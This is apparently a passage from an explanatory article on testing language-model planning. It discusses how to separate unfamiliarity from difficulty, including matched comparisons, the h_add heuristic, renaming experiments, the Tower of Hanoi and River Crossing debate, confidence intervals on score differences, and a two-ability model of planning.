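Testers who find no signs of exposure can still compare scores. Suppose a model solves 80% of Blocksworld problems but only 50% of the problems in a newly written domain. It may have relied on memories of Blocksworld that don't help in the new domain, or the new problems may be harder. Testers can't tell which from these scores alone, because the domains differ in both familiarity and difficulty.

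### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison changes either unfamiliarity or difficulty and holds the other fixed. Renaming does this by changing a problem's words while keeping its structure. If the rules are new, the structure has to change too. Testers then need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any language model's score, and they should compare only problems that are equally hard by that measure.

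In this invented example, matching removes the whole gap between 80% and 50%:

| | Known domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with short plans | 72 of 80 solved | 18 of 20 solved |
| Problems with long plans | 8 of 20 solved | 32 of 80 solved |
| **Total** | **80 of 100** | **50 of 100** |

The model solves 90% of the short problems and 40% of the long ones in both domains. Its overall success rate is lower in the new domain only because that test has more long problems.

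Human scores can also measure difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, than on the 2024 one, but language models did worse. If the 2025 exam was easier, difficulty can't explain the models' lower scores, but exposure to the 2024 questions might. This evidence is only suggestive, because different students sat the exam each year and models may find different questions hard than people do.

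### Plan length and a way to estimate it

An obvious measure of a planning problem's difficulty is the length of its shortest plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi find this length with breadth-first search, which explores every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. The search soon becomes slow, so they also compare several quick estimates. The best is h_add, a decades-old formula from classical planning.

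The formula pretends that actions never delete facts. It asks how many rounds of actions each unmet goal then needs, and adds up the answers:

h_add = sum of the rounds in which the unmet goals first appear

The three-block problem from the opening section starts with C on A and B on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Round | Some of the facts that first appear |
|---|---|
| 1 | holding C, A clear, holding B |
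| 2 | holding A, B on C |
| 3 | A on B |

One goal appears in round 2 and the other in round 3, so h_add = 2 + 3 = 5. The shortest real plan has six steps. The estimate misses the step that puts C down, because the arm still counts as empty after it has picked C up. (The usual textbook version of h_add adds up the costs of preconditions instead of counting rounds, and also gives 5 here.)

Debnath and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well the h_add estimate orders problems by the length of their shortest plans. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across Blocksworld, Logistics and a renamed Blocksworld, the correlation averaged 0.931 for h_add, 0.802 for the number of unmet goals and 0.657 for the number of objects.

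These correlations cover only fairly easy problems, because the search stopped after 12 steps or 5,000 states, which excluded between 18% and 37% of the problems in each domain. Even with a high correlation within each domain, an estimate of 8 may not mean the same thing in two domains, so matching on true plan length is safer when a search can find it.

The h_add estimate is least reliable when a problem is hard because of what its actions undo. In Twin Doors, the invented domain in which walking through a door shuts it, h_add gives 3 for the lamp problem whether the doors switch or always stay open. The real plan has five steps if the doors switch and four if they stay open. A tester who used h_add to match Twin Doors with an older domain would underestimate how hard Twin Doors is, and might then blame a low score on unfamiliarity.

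Even the true plan length leaves out much of what makes a problem hard for a language model. In one of the study's samples, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B solved 12 of 40 Blocksworld problems and none of 40 Logistics problems. Three smaller models also solved no Logistics problems. Yet the median plan, among problems the search could solve, had four steps in Blocksworld and five in Logistics. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since both domains are old and widely published.

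### The same problems under more and more new names

Debnath and colleagues also gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless symbols. This comparison needs no estimate of difficulty because only the names changed.

| Names replaced | Valid plans, out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% |
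| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% |

The model attempted a plan every time, so refusals did not contribute to the fall of 27.5 points. All five versions have the same states and shortest plans, so the fall must come from the names. Unfamiliar names can hinder a model in ways unrelated to memorisation, so the fall is not a measure of memorisation.

The same study accidentally shows why it matters to test the same problems under both sets of names. On separate samples of 40 problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% under ordinary names and 35% under meaningless ones, which on its own would suggest that renaming did no harm. Because the two samples contained different problems, this result is much less trustworthy than the comparison on identical problems.

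The experiment was small, though. It tested one model from 2024 in one domain, on problems whose shortest plans had at most ten steps. Newer models may not show a drop of the same size. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved only about 6% fewer competition problems when names were randomized.

### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

*The Illusion of Thinking* contains the best-known attempt to infer unfamiliarity by comparing two puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that grow as pieces are added, with 25 attempts at each size.

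In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
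|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Almost always solved it |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | Made over 100 correct moves before its first error |
| Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | Made its first error within 50 moves |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for two | 11 | Failed after about four moves |

The River Crossing problem should have been the easiest of the four, judging by the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training. This argument compares two puzzles matched for difficulty, so it works only if the number of moves is a fair measure of difficulty for both.

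In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out a more basic fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues originally included such problems and counted every answer to them as a failure. They have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the contrast in the table stands because the models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

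Lawsen also argues that output limits cut the Hanoi answers short. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, which need about 40,950. But most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan reran the puzzle and found some support for this suggestion. From nine disks on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working through the algorithm.

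That explains the results for the largest puzzles better than those for eight disks, where the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar limit of roughly seven to eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1.

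A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the failures either. If the rate were constant, a model that gets all 31 moves right 95% of the time should get all 255 right about 66% of the time (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). But from eight disks on, almost none of the solutions in Claude's reasoning traces were correct, so the error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

Lawsen's strongest point is that Hanoi takes many moves but almost no search. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg along, always in the same direction. Between those moves, only one legal move doesn't involve the smallest disk, so a solver who knows this pattern never has to choose. In River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, 21 different groups could make the first crossing, but only nine keep everyone safe, and even a safe crossing may not bring the solver closer to a solution.

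Shojaee and colleagues counter that an 11-move River Crossing solution has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi solution. That matters for a solver that has to search in both puzzles, but not for one that has already learned the Hanoi routine. So familiarity may well explain part of the contrast, because the Hanoi routine is well known, even if River Crossing examples are not scarce.

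The scarcity explanation is also doubtful for the problem in the table. Three pairs and a boat for two is the classic form of an old puzzle, better known with jealous husbands or with missionaries and cannibals. The model may have failed to recognise the puzzle because the version with actors and agents is less common, but that would be an effect of wording.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with that problem. In ten attempts at each size, it also reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat for three. Written solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare, so that size should have been harder if scarcity were the main obstacle. But a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, and the solution takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings.

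Lawsen got several models past the Hanoi limit by asking for a program instead of a list of moves. In a small number of trials, the models nearly always wrote a correct program for the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. This shows that they knew the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because programming textbooks have used Hanoi as an example for decades.

The criticism does not undermine one finding of Shojaee and colleagues. When they put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before, both in Tower of Hanoi and in a puzzle about jumping checkers. Not knowing the method therefore can't have been the main obstacle. The models had trouble carrying out a long procedure exactly, which would lower their scores in both familiar and unfamiliar domains.

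Later models can carry out much longer procedures. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid plan in Miconic, the elevator domain, with 1,729 steps, more than in a ten-disk Hanoi solution. GPT-6 Astra wrote sliding-puzzle solutions of about 125 moves with no illegal moves. Neither result is for Hanoi, but both show that the 2025 failures were not caused by a fixed limit of about 100 moves.

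In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small problems and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They treat this abrupt drop as a sign that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning, but a constant error rate per move can also produce a steep fall. A model that makes 99% of its Tower of Hanoi moves correctly would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and under 1% with nine.

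### How much of a difference is chance

Before explaining a difference between two scores, testers should check whether chance alone could have produced it. In the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems (75.6%) with ordinary names and 31 (68.9%) with random names, a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, would be

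√(0.756 × 0.244 / 45 + 0.689 × 0.311 / 45) = 0.094

The approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, runs from −11.8 to +25.1 points. The data are compatible with renaming lowering the model's success rate by 25 points, and also with renaming raising it. To detect a true difference as large as the observed one four times out of five, the test would need about 700 problems in each version.

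In fact both versions use the same 45 problems, which can make the comparison more precise. What matters then is how many problems the model solved only under ordinary names (b) and only under random names (c):

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/45) / 45

The difference b − c must be 3, but the published totals don't give b and c separately. The interval is narrowest, from −0.6 to +14.0 points, if the model solved 3 problems only under ordinary names and none only under random names. If those numbers were 8 and 5, it would run from −8.9 to +22.2. The interval includes zero in every case, so we can't conclude from these scores that renaming hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro in Blocksworld. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 of the same problems under ordinary names and 39 under random ones, and it is hard to see how random strings could have helped.

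Larger differences are easier to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 157 to 93 of all 360 problems, a drop of 17.8 percentage points. The confidence interval for that drop would run from about 11 to 25 points even if the two sets of problems were treated as independent samples. Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 40 Blocksworld problems, and its fall from 27 to 16 solved can also be distinguished from chance unless it solved many problems only after renaming.

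### Two abilities behind one score

A total score can also hide what went wrong, because planning may depend on more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities in the answers of open Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,040 questions of eight types from ACPBench-Hard, the open-ended version of ACPBench.

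They compared several statistical models of how ability and difficulty produce a correct answer. The one they preferred has two abilities and multiplies their chances of success:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts each difference θ − b into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.20, the chance of a correct answer is their product, 0.19, and raising the 0.95 to 1 would increase it only to 0.20. In the alternative version, which adds the abilities together, strength in one could make up for weakness in the other.

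The multiplying version predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7% for the version with a single ability. The improvement is modest, but the multiplying version also did best on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, applying the rules to the current state, from structural enumeration, working out what is reachable and what every plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. On questions about which facts are reachable, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 70.0% when the prompt supplied the complete set of reachable facts. When it had to write a program to compute that set, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the program contained a wrong description of the problem.

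If whole plans depend on the two abilities in the same way, a model could get the same score in two new domains for different reasons. If its probabilities of success on the two abilities were 0.9 and 0.5 in one domain and 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, it would solve 45% of problems in both. In Twin Doors, a model with weak operational reasoning might walk through a door that has just shut. A model with weak enumeration might make only legal moves but start through the blue door and trap itself in the study. The small fine-tuned models that made legal moves in untrained domains but never reached the goal seem to have been weak at enumeration.

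A familiar domain can hide a model's weakness at enumerating reachable states, because a known routine makes enumeration unnecessary. In Blocksworld, for example, a model can take every tower apart and then rebuild, without working out which states are reachable. In a domain with no known routine, the same weakness would lower the score sharply, even if the plans didn't need to be any longer. Attributing the drop to memorisation alone or difficulty alone would then be misleading, because the routine had been compensating for the weakness.

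The study didn't test this directly, because it didn't compare familiar domains with new ones. It also included none of the strongest commercial models. But testers could ask both types of question in a new domain alongside the full planning problems. The questions should be open-ended, because providing possible answers leaves the model with much less to enumerate. The models were right 63% of the time when judging whether a given action could ever become possible, where guessing would give about 50%, but less than 3% of the time when they had to name an action that never could.
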